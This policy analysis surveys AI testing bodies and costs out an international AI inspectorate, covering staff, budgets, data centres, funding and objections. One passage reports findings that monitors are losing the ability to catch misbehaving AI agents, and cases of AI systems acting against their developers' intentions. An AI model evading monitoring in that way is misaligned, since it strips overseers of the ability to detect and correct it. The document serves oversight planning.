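Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) probably has the largest budget of the five. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and tests leading models before public release. In 2025 it had over 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year (around €76 million), nearly as much as the OPCW spends in total. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October, without specifying the period it would cover. If spread over three years, this would raise the annual budget to £106 million.

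AISI can also use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, which it shares with other researchers. Even with the whole machine to itself, AISI would need about a year and a half to repeat a training run of 10^26 operations. Testing a model takes far less computing than training it because the model only has to run, and it often runs on the developer's own machines.

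No British law obliges a company to give AISI a model or to follow its advice. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan describes the institute's work as collaboration. He says it measures what models can do, recommends ways to reduce risks, and has found many vulnerabilities. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told ministers that this testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review. It seems harsh to blame the testers, since they can't block a release, but their lack of that power is a good reason to review the approach.

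The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It has had a few dozen staff and roughly $10 million a year, about a ninth of AISI's budget. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models, but it has no legal power of its own to demand access. In 2025, it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing permission, because anyone could download them. An international body could do the same with any openly available model, but the strongest American models are not openly available.

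The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which runs it, has been able to demand documents from developers and test general-purpose models on the EU market, with access to their source code if necessary. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 training operations, a requirement close to an arms-control declaration. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them write guidance or support European industry. It planned to spend about €9 million on outside help with evaluating risks.

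Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*. That is about A$7.5 million a year, enough for 25 people if each costs A$300,000 including equipment and overheads. The institute is advisory, and no AI-specific law backs it. Anthropic has agreed to carry out joint safety evaluations with it, alongside the American, British and Japanese institutes.

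METR also has a few dozen staff. It is funded mainly by donations, including a $17 million grant in 2024. It does not charge companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It investigates incidents too, and in August 2026 it published its findings on the July break-in at Hugging Face.

| Body | Staff | Money | Can it demand a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | £66 million a year (2025), plus £120 million announced in 2026 | No |
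| US CAISI | A few dozen | About $10 million a year | No |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 (2025), only some of them testers | – | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Australia's institute | – | A$29.9 million over four years | No |
| METR | A few dozen | Donations, including $17 million in 2024 | No |

A dash means there is no reliable figure. Staff and budget figures without a date are approximate, and some may have grown during 2026.

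### A UN panel that reads the evidence

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership than any of these bodies but does no testing. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025, and the United Nations scheduled the panel's preliminary report for 1 July 2026. Its 40 experts summarise existing research in annual reports and can publish shorter, more lightly reviewed briefs in between. They have no laboratory and no right to ask for a model.

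Governments deliberately gave the panel little support. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they limited the UN's role to administration and logistics. They also split this work among several UN agencies rather than assigning it to one office, because the agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. The panel's home page lists no budget. If each expert spent 20 days a year on the panel's work, their combined effort would equal 3.6 full-time staff.

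This arrangement is probably good enough for telling diplomats which risks are real and which thresholds make sense. But the panel depends on research that others publish, and AI companies fund much of it. Four of the panel's experts work mainly for large American technology companies, so they know how developers work, but their presence makes the panel somewhat less independent.

### Zero Energy, from construction to result

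AISI's tests of two OpenAI models show what a well-funded testing body can do. AISI ran the models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into), and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate areas, for corporate systems, management and research. Each uses Active Directory, Microsoft's software for controlling who can log in to what. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software monitors the machines for attacks.

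The model started on a networked computer with no login for the company's systems. It had to recover the password hash of the research area's main administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. Testers gave it only this goal. In AISI's earlier ranges, the builders had planted a series of weaknesses that led to the target. Zero Energy's builders planted no such route, so the model had to find one they had not intended.

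| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The model's success in all 12 runs is fairly firm evidence that its success rate is high, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of solving all 12.

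The costs in the table cover only the use of the model. If the average run cost about the same as the median one, all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost around $2,000. Building the range took five months. If eight specialists worked on it throughout, at £120,000 a year each including overheads, their time cost £400,000, or about $540,000. On those assumptions, building the range cost more than 250 times as much as the 12 runs.

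Much of the expertise came from outside AISI. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security. SpecterOps had also worked on earlier ranges, according to a testimonial from AISI that the firm published (SpecterOps, 2026). *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI had moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own networks, with several operating systems and defensive tools. This work takes people who can run a corporate network, people who attack such networks for a living, and engineers who can keep an AI agent working for days and reconstruct what it did.

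Even this team misconfigured a router, which let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The range also had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. OpenAI's safeguards were off too, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. AISI thought better software around the models or a bigger budget might have improved their results. It concluded that the tests supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

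The range stayed difficult for much less time than AISI had expected, according to its chief executive, Henry de Zoete. It was only in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Once every new model can solve a range, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous. A testing body therefore has to keep building harder tests, and will sometimes spend months on one that is out of date by the time it opens.

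A testing body has to test for more than hacking. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, so a testing body must keep researchers who can judge a model without relying on its written reasoning. It also needs security staff to contain the models it tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites recent cases of AI systems behaving in ways their developers did not intend, including one during the institute's own testing.

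### Access on the companies' terms

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it. Twelve runs of median length add up to 185 hours, so AISI must have run at least two copies of the range almost continuously. Four days were enough for this automated test, but a study of whether a model helps novices carry out biological experiments can take weeks.

Companies decide who gets access to their models before release. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A company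 could exclude an evaluator from its next release for publishing an embarrassing result. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

If a model stays on the developer's computers during testing, the developer may be able to see the test questions and train its next model to handle them. An evaluator that runs the model itself has to guard it against theft. The trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues proposed for checking training records could help with both problems, but nobody has yet built one for this purpose.

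Using a company's models also costs money, which companies are willing to cover. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, while the government is putting in £100 million. The lab has little reason to refuse the credits because it will study biological threats, but an inspectorate should be as wary of credits from the companies it inspects as of any voluntary contribution.

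The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors they choose. This is overstated, since AISI is a public body that designs its own tests, but the underlying complaint is fair because AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. The federation proposes an American clearinghouse, funded by an opt-in industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. This would stop companies from choosing the most lenient auditor, but auditors would still need a right to access the model.

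### The American framework for access before release

The United States has moved partway from voluntary to compulsory access. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice.

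These events show that the American government can get a great deal of access from its own developers without a new law. They are less encouraging for an international body, because the American government would hold that access and has shared little about the process even at home. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a more formal system in July. Up to 30 days before release, companies would submit their models to an American standards body based on the brokerage regulator FINRA. The body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. The full 30 days would give testers more than seven times as long as AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

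Industry would fund a body of this kind, which worries three authors writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. They compare such a body to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose letting companies fund shared testing equipment while neutral sources pay for writing the standards. This looks workable for a rich country, but an international body that got its neutral funding from member states would face the late payments that have hurt the OPCW.

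They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The test results would need protection too. During the Zero Energy runs, the models devised new attack techniques, and a detailed record of those runs could help real attackers. An international staff would make such records harder to protect, because the body would have to decide whether a Chinese employee may read how an American model broke into a network, and whether an American employee may read the same about a Chinese model.

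### Recruiting and keeping testers

The people who can do this work could earn much more at the companies whose models they test. These are approximate ranges for technical staff, based on recent advertisements and official pay scales:

| Employer | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €50,000–100,000, plus allowances |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–145,000 ($87,000–195,000) |
| US CAISI | Up to just under $200,000 |
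| METR | $250,000–400,000 |
| Leading AI companies | $300,000–500,000, plus shares |

AI company employees can receive shares worth more than their salaries. OpenAI's share awards reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which no public body could match for a large staff.

AISI has nonetheless recruited well. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Some researchers will accept a lower salary to work on public safety, and few other jobs give access to unreleased models from several competing companies. Raising pay by £150,000 for each of 100 specialists would cost £15 million a year, or 23% of AISI's 2025 budget. A government could afford that, but it might struggle to justify paying testers far more than the prime minister.

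Most evidence on staff turnover comes from individual departures. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. AISI has had at least three heads since 2023. If a quarter of a testing body's 100 specialists left each year, it would have to recruit 25 replacements annually, compared with about 15 for the OPCW's 103 inspectors. New recruits would need security checks before they could access an unreleased model.

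Staff who move between AI companies and a testing body keep the body's knowledge current, because expertise has increasingly concentrated in the private sector, according to a Council on Foreign Relations publication. This movement also creates a conflict of interest, because testers who hope to work for a company may hesitate to fail its model. A rule against joining a developer for a year after leaving would reduce the temptation but put off some good candidates. An international body would probably find recruitment harder still if its members insisted on a wide spread of nationalities, because most people with relevant experience work in a few countries.

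### Models that nobody hands over

A model test provides evidence about one set of parameters, used with particular software and settings. Evaluators who record a hash of the parameters can later check whether the developer released the same version, if they can access the released copy. But running Zero Energy on that model, however many times, would give them no information about a stronger model stored elsewhere.

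To rule out an undisclosed model, inspectors would have to account for the computing that could have produced it. A developer with a million chips as fast as the H100 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three days, or some 125 such runs in a year, yet it might hand over only four models. Most of its chips would be busy serving users and running small experiments, but tests of the four models can't confirm this. Inspectors would need the chip registers, job logs and site visits described earlier, along with people who know how to use them, whereas AISI and METR mainly employ researchers who know how to study models.

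The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model once it knows about it, but it depends largely on developers to report their models. Its powers also concern models on the European market, so they may not cover a more capable model that a company uses only in its American laboratories, perhaps to help develop the next one.

Testers may still find useful clues. If a company's computing power has tripled but the model it submits is no better than last year's, an evaluator has reason to ask how the company used the extra chips. It might be hiding its best model, or a training run might have failed. Inspectors would have to look at the training records to find out.

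Australia already has expertise in both verification and AI, but in separate offices. Its Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office handles the country's nuclear and chemical verification duties, and its AI institute works with developers. The Lowy Institute points out that nothing connects the two. Lowy wants the government to fund a joint research programme on AI verification, open to universities and data-centre operators. Australia has no leading AI developer to protect, although China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Australia also has 160 data centres, and a few willing operators would be enough to start testing building-level power meters under real conditions.

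## An estimate of staff, budget and equipment

No government or research group appears to have published a budget or staffing plan for an international AI inspectorate, so the estimate below is original. It is based on the costs of existing bodies, adapted to AI, with assumptions filling the gaps. Readers can replace these assumptions with better ones. Amounts are in euros at 2026 prices, converted at about $1.17 to the euro.

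### How many sites there are to inspect

Epoch AI, which uses satellite images and permits to track AI infrastructure, listed 99 large AI data centres in late November 2026. It counts neighbouring buildings with the same owner or operator as one site. The computing equipment at the 99 sites can draw a total of 15.7 gigawatts, an average of about 160 megawatts each. Most of the sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas.

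Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. If the missing sites were as large as the 99 listed ones, the world would have about 215 sites (99 ÷ 0.46), with a range of 125 to 330. The missing sites are probably smaller, because Epoch expects to overlook many below 100 megawatts. If they were half as large on average, the total would be about 330.

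The low case uses 100 sites, roughly the number already on the list, and the central case uses 200. The high case uses 500 because a separate Epoch database of AI computing clusters has over 500 entries, some of them small. These numbers will go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows 86 sites on the list in mid-September, though some of the growth since then comes from better searching.

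A few sites matter far more than the rest. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100 chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, it could reach a cap of 10^26 operations in about two days, and the fifth-largest site could do so in about four. Much smaller sites are also a concern. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of about 100,000 H100s, 7% of Colossus 2's, and could reach the cap in a month.

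### A support office and a testing body

A support office for 200 sites would need about 12 people. If each site filed a declaration every quarter, and an analyst spent one day reading it and following up on missing entries, the work would take 800 days a year, enough to occupy four analysts. Three more people could organise meetings, and another three could run and protect the database. The office would also need a lawyer and a head. The OPCW's budget is about €174,000 a post. At that rate, staff would cost €2.1 million, and translation and secure data storage might bring the total to €3 million. That total is more than twice the rough estimate for the biological convention's support unit.

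A testing body costs much more because of the people it has to hire. IFP, an American think tank, estimated in 2026 that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the US government has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. CAISI has about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan. IFP assumed a cost of about $350,000 (€300,000) per employee, based on a salary of $195,200. It added 10% for other overheads, and then another 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing.

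At the same rate, 100 technical staff for an international testing body would cost €30 million a year. IFP allows one support post for every six to ten technical staff, but an international body would need more because it would stand alone, while CAISI sits inside a larger agency. With 50 support staff at about €175,000 each, and IFP's percentages for everything else, the total comes to about €50 million. That is less than AISI's €76 million, and it assumes that companies provide most of the computing.

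A testing body should plan to keep its test builders permanently. IFP expects tests to last many years once built, so that staff can move on to other work, but AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests that tests will not last that long.

### The staffing formula

For an inspection body, the number of visiting inspectors follows from five quantities:

inspectors = (sites × visits a year × people per visit × days per visit) ÷ field days per inspector a year

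Suppose the body visits each of 200 sites twice a year, and each visit takes five people six days. That makes 12,000 person-days of fieldwork a year. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, the body needs 120 inspectors.

Five people for six days is a modest team for a large site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes what such a visit would involve. Inspectors would find chips chosen at random from the register, check some of them for tampering and look for undeclared chips. They would compare the building with its plans to check for secret rooms, while colleagues watched the exits so that nobody could move chips ahead of the search. The same paper reports that a full inventory of a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, or 70 to 140 field days, compared with 30 for the AI visit.

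Assuming 100 field days per inspector is optimistic. IAEA inspectors average around 50, including travel. At that rate, the same programme would need 240 inspectors. AI inspectors might manage more days because many sites are close together, so a team in Texas could visit several on one trip. The central case assumes 75 days, which requires 160 inspectors.

### From inspectors to a whole organisation

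Two visits a year could easily miss a violation that takes two days. The central case therefore includes two inspectors on duty around the clock at each of the ten largest sites, which requires ten people per site, or 100 in all. They would guard the body's instruments, spot-check job logs and notice when new equipment arrives.

Analysts would search for sites that nobody had declared. Epoch's researchers find data centres by looking for large cooling units outside a building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, then consulting building and air-quality permits. They once found a group of Amazon data centres in Mississippi when they knew only the county. But they also once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin had 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of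 thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Permits are also much harder to obtain in some countries, so analysts would have to rely more on images there.

Spending three days a year on each of some 1,300 data centres above 10 megawatts would take 18 analysts. The central case adds 12 people to trace chip sales and five to follow up tips, for a total of 35. The five who follow up tips may be the most productive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* examined four countries where the IAEA had investigated secret nuclear sites. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq, its inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

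The central case also includes 50 model testers, half as many as in the testing body, assuming that national institutes would share the work. Another 60 engineers would maintain instruments, examine training records and run the secure computers used to repeat parts of the training.

These 405 people would need support staff. The OPCW has 211 posts in inspections and verification, and 230 in security, management, translation, external relations and administration, or 1.09 support posts for each operational one. Its legal office has nine people, its language service 29 and its information services 21. The CTBTO has about 0.52 support posts for each operational one. The estimate uses 0.8, roughly halfway between the two ratios, and puts a quarter of the support posts in security because the body would hold so many trade secrets.

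| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Field days per inspector a year | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Visiting inspectors | 60 | 160 | 600 |
| Resident inspectors | 50 (5 sites) | 100 (10 sites) | 250 (25 sites) |
| Analysts | 15 | 35 | 80 |
| Model testers | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Engineers | 25 | 60 | 150 |
| Security | 34 | 81 | 236 |
| Legal, translation, management and administration | 102 | 243 | 708 |
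| **Total staff** | **306** | **729** | **2,124** |

In the central case, the body would have more staff than the OPCW, which has 471 posts, but fewer than the IAEA's safeguards department, which has about 900 staff. In the high case, it would have more than twice as many staff as that department.

### Turning headcount into money

This estimate puts the cost of most staff at €175,000 each, close to the OPCW's average, and the cost of testers and engineers at €300,000 each, as in IFP's figures. The difference is mainly pay. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a job advertisement that closed in February 2026, offered about $105,000 a year, and the salary in IFP's figures is 86% higher.

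The estimate assumes that test computing runs on secure clusters of 512 chips. One cluster could repeat 0.1% of a training run at the cap in about six days, so it could check about 60 runs a year. At Epoch's figure of $38 billion a gigawatt for AI data centres, each cluster would cost roughly €20 million. Metal shielding and guard posts might raise that to €30 million, or €7.5 million a year if the cluster is replaced every four years. The central case has three clusters so that no single country hosts them all.

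The assumed costs are €4,000 per person per visit for travel and €100,000 a year per site for cameras, seals and power meters, including maintenance. The figure for instruments is about five times what the IAEA spends on equipment per site, because AI data centres are large and the instruments are new.

| € million a year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most staff, at €175,000 | 45.7 | 108.3 | 328.0 |
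| Testers and engineers, at €300,000 | 13.5 | 33.0 | 75.0 |
| Travel | 4.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| Secure clusters (1, 3 or 5) | 7.5 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Instruments at sites | 10.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Computer systems and satellite images | 10.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| **Total** | **90.7** | **206.8** | **540.5** |
| Start-up costs, paid once | About 110 | About 250 | About 500 |

In the central case, start-up costs would include €90 million for the first clusters, €50 million for instruments and €50 million for a secure headquarters. Training the 260 inspectors for six months would cost €23 million. Another €33 million would pay the testers and engineers for the year before inspections began, when they would have to write the tests and procedures.

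Two comparisons suggest that the central figure is reasonable. It works out to about €1 million a site, the same as the IAEA's intensive monitoring of Iran. At the IAEA's average cost of €12,200 per field day, 12,000 field days would cost €146 million. That is close to the €153 million that the central case costs without its resident inspectors and model testers, whose work the IAEA's average largely leaves out.

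The central budget is very small by the standards of the AI industry. At Epoch's rate, the 99 listed sites cost about $600 billion to build, and the budget is 0.04% of that. Operators would also lose some computing time during inspections. If inspectors examined 5,000 chips a year, and each examination put 100 chips out of use for a day, the world's 20 million leading AI chips would lose less than 0.01% of their computing time.

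The budget would not buy the best inspections researchers have proposed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI, whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. According to the paper, this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Which assumptions matter most

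Changing one assumption at a time in the central case, and keeping 0.8 support posts for each operational one, gives these totals:

| Change to the central case | Annual cost (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Monthly visits to every site | 499 |
| Resident inspectors at 50 sites | 333 |
| 500 sites | 324 |
| Resident inspectors at 20 chip factories as well | 270 |
| Testers and engineers cost €600,000 each | 240 |
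| 50 field days per inspector | 232 |
| Support staff at the OPCW's ratio | 227 |
| **No change** | **207** |
| Visits of two days by three people | 163 |

The budget depends most on how often inspectors check a site. Pay has a smaller effect than the debate about recruiting AI talent might suggest, since doubling the cost of the 110 specialists would add only 16% to the budget.

The table also shows why instruments are worth developing. A site with 100,000 chips could break the cap in a month, so without reliable instruments inspectors would need to visit at least monthly, at an extra cost of €292 million a year. The central case instead includes €20 million for instruments. But power meters still need trials at real sites, so in its first years the body would either need a much higher budget or have less confidence in its findings.

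Good instruments would replace some visits and shorten others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would inspect only the largest clusters. To protect trade secrets, its inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. If three people could do that in two days, the central case would need 32 visiting inspectors instead of 160.

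The choice of rule can change the cost more than anything in the table. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on collections of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. The world has at least 10,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and 16 H100s use far less power than that. Even sending two people to each of 10,000 sites for one three-day visit a year would take 800 inspectors. The proposal would be affordable only if owners moved their chips into a few hundred large buildings, so the body would need the power to require this.

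### The smallest body that could verify anything

To gather evidence that does not all come from the inspected party, an inspectorate needs at least:

- 12 inspectors, enough for two teams of five with cover for illness and leave;
- eight engineers to confirm that the chips are real and repeat parts of training runs;
- six analysts to trace chip sales and decide where to go;
- four model testers;
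- 24 people for security, law, translation and administration.

That makes 54 people. Together with one secure cluster and instruments at 15 sites, they would cost about €26 million a year, about 20 times as much as the biological convention's support unit. The inspectors could make 30 visits a year, enough to see each of the 15 sites twice. That might be adequate for a narrow agreement about the largest data centres. If the agreement covered 200 sites and one was in violation, 30 visits to different sites chosen at random would have a 15% chance of including it.

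The body would need engineers, analysts and security staff. Without engineers, its inspectors could spend a day recording the serial numbers of replicas, as the manufacturer's staff did in the New York smuggling case. Without analysts, they would choose sites from a list written by the host government. No company would give them access to a valuable model unless the body had competent security staff.

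Narrower tasks require fewer resources. A dozen good testers could establish whether a single model has one particular dangerous capability, if the developer handed over the model.

### How this compares with published proposals

The nearest published sizing is a rough calculation in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. It estimates how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a serious violation, meaning the diversion of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. The number is

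n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

where P is the detection probability, M is the number of diverted chips and N is the number of chips in the world. With a deliberately high N of 2.5 billion, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips. It gives no staff or budget total, but it concludes that inspections would cost less than ten times as much as the IAEA's, relative to the size of the world economy.

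At ten minutes a chip, examining 580,000 chips would take about 12,000 eight-hour days, which happens to match the number of field days in the worked case. But today's total is nearer 20 million chips, and inspectors would need to examine about 4,600 of them to catch a diversion of 10,000, which would take under 100 days. Most of the 12,000 field days would therefore go to travelling, checking records and searching buildings rather than examining chips.

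Better figures are available for national and regional bodies. The EU's AI Office, which can inspect companies' premises, is hiring 40 people, which will bring its staff to about 165, according to Forkast. The central case has over four times as many staff, and most of the difference comes from inspectors who travel or live near a site. An international body would probably lack the EU office's power to fine companies, so it would need more inspectors.

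### Who would pay

Assessed contributions give a body a legal claim to its money, but it can still run short if a few large contributors don't pay on time. The United States and China account for 45% of the IAEA's budget, or about $250 million, and both have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. If the same two countries owed 45% of the central budget and neither paid for a year, the body would be €93 million short, more than five months' spending.

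Voluntary contributions can pay for things that some members oppose. They suit one-off expenses, such as the first secure cluster or trials of power meters, but inspectors' salaries need a steadier source of funding.

The inspected party could also pay. Under the chemical treaty, owners of weapons already reimburse some of the cost of verifying their destruction. The OPCW expects only €247,835 in such reimbursements in 2026, because little destruction remains. An AI body could charge each declared site a fee, which in the central case would be about €1 million a year. The average site costs about $6 billion to build.

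A levy on chips might be easier to collect than site fees, because few companies make the most advanced chips. Epoch estimates that each new gigawatt of capacity includes $26 billion of servers and networking. A levy of 0.1% would raise $26 million per gigawatt, so ten new gigawatts a year would more than cover the central budget of about $240 million. If chip sales collapsed, revenue would fall, but the body would still need to inspect the chips already installed. The United States would also have to agree, since most of the companies that design these chips are based there.

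Developers could fund an oversight body directly, as brokerage firms fund FINRA. The idea has support in Washington, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed it with the industry (King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*). But it seems the worst way to fund an inspectorate, which would face the same conflict of interest as credit-rating agencies did when they were paid by the issuers they rated. A levy fixed by treaty would avoid most of this problem, since a company couldn't withhold it after a bad report.

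The best arrangement is probably a mixture of assessed contributions to pay the staff and a chip levy to build up a reserve of six months' spending, about €100 million in the central case. The reserve would let inspectors keep working through a year like the OPCW's 2026.

### Objections

Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that verification is practically impossible in technical terms. He said that advanced projects are secret, AI has a huge number of users, and people can easily build it into other systems.

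He is right about finished models, which fit on a portable drive and which no inspectorate in this estimate could track. The equipment for training the largest models is easier to track because a few companies own most of it. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An inspectorate could start with those five companies and a few hundred buildings.

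The objection becomes stronger if developers learn to train a model across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, in which case inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips. The high case allows for some distributed training, but not for thousands of sites.

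Another objection is that rivals could check each other without a new body. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to New START, a nuclear treaty that allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections each a year. These were short, structured visits to count specific hardware, and the paper considers them a suggestive precedent for data centres. Similar visits would also be cheap, since 18 visits by five people for six days would take 540 field days, the work of about seven inspectors on each side.

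For a first agreement between the United States and China, this may well be the most realistic option. But arrangements between two governments break down easily. The United States and Russia suspended their New START inspections during the pandemic, while the IAEA kept working, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine. Two governments also can't inspect a third country's sites without its consent, and Epoch's list already includes large data centres in Malaysia.

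AI could do some, perhaps much, of the inspectors' work. If models did half the work of the analysts, testers, engineers and administrative staff in the central case, the body would save about €41 million a year, or a fifth of its budget. It would still need people to open servers, fit instruments and guard them, at least until both sides trust robots to do it.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more ambitious possibility, in which an AI system that both sides trust examines a secret model and reveals only whether it complies. This could ease the conflict between thorough inspection and trade secrecy. But the most capable systems come from the companies and countries the body would inspect, so rivals would be slow to trust those systems. Scher and Thiergart say the approach depends on favourable developments in AI technology. Until then, human inspectors would have to make the final judgement.

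The most serious objection is that access matters more than money, and the history of Iraq, Syria and Iran supports it. If the body had the full central-case budget but governments refused entry to half the sites, a government planning a violation would use one of the closed sites, and doubling the number of inspectors would not help.

This is a good reason to settle access before spending €207 million a year, but some earlier spending is worthwhile because inspectors can get in and still misread what they see, as happened at Al Hakam. Governments could limit the risk by hiring in stages, as they did before the chemical treaty took effect. The 54-person body could train, write procedures and hold trial inspections at willing companies while diplomats negotiated. Members would pay for the other 675 posts only once enough countries had agreed to open their sites.
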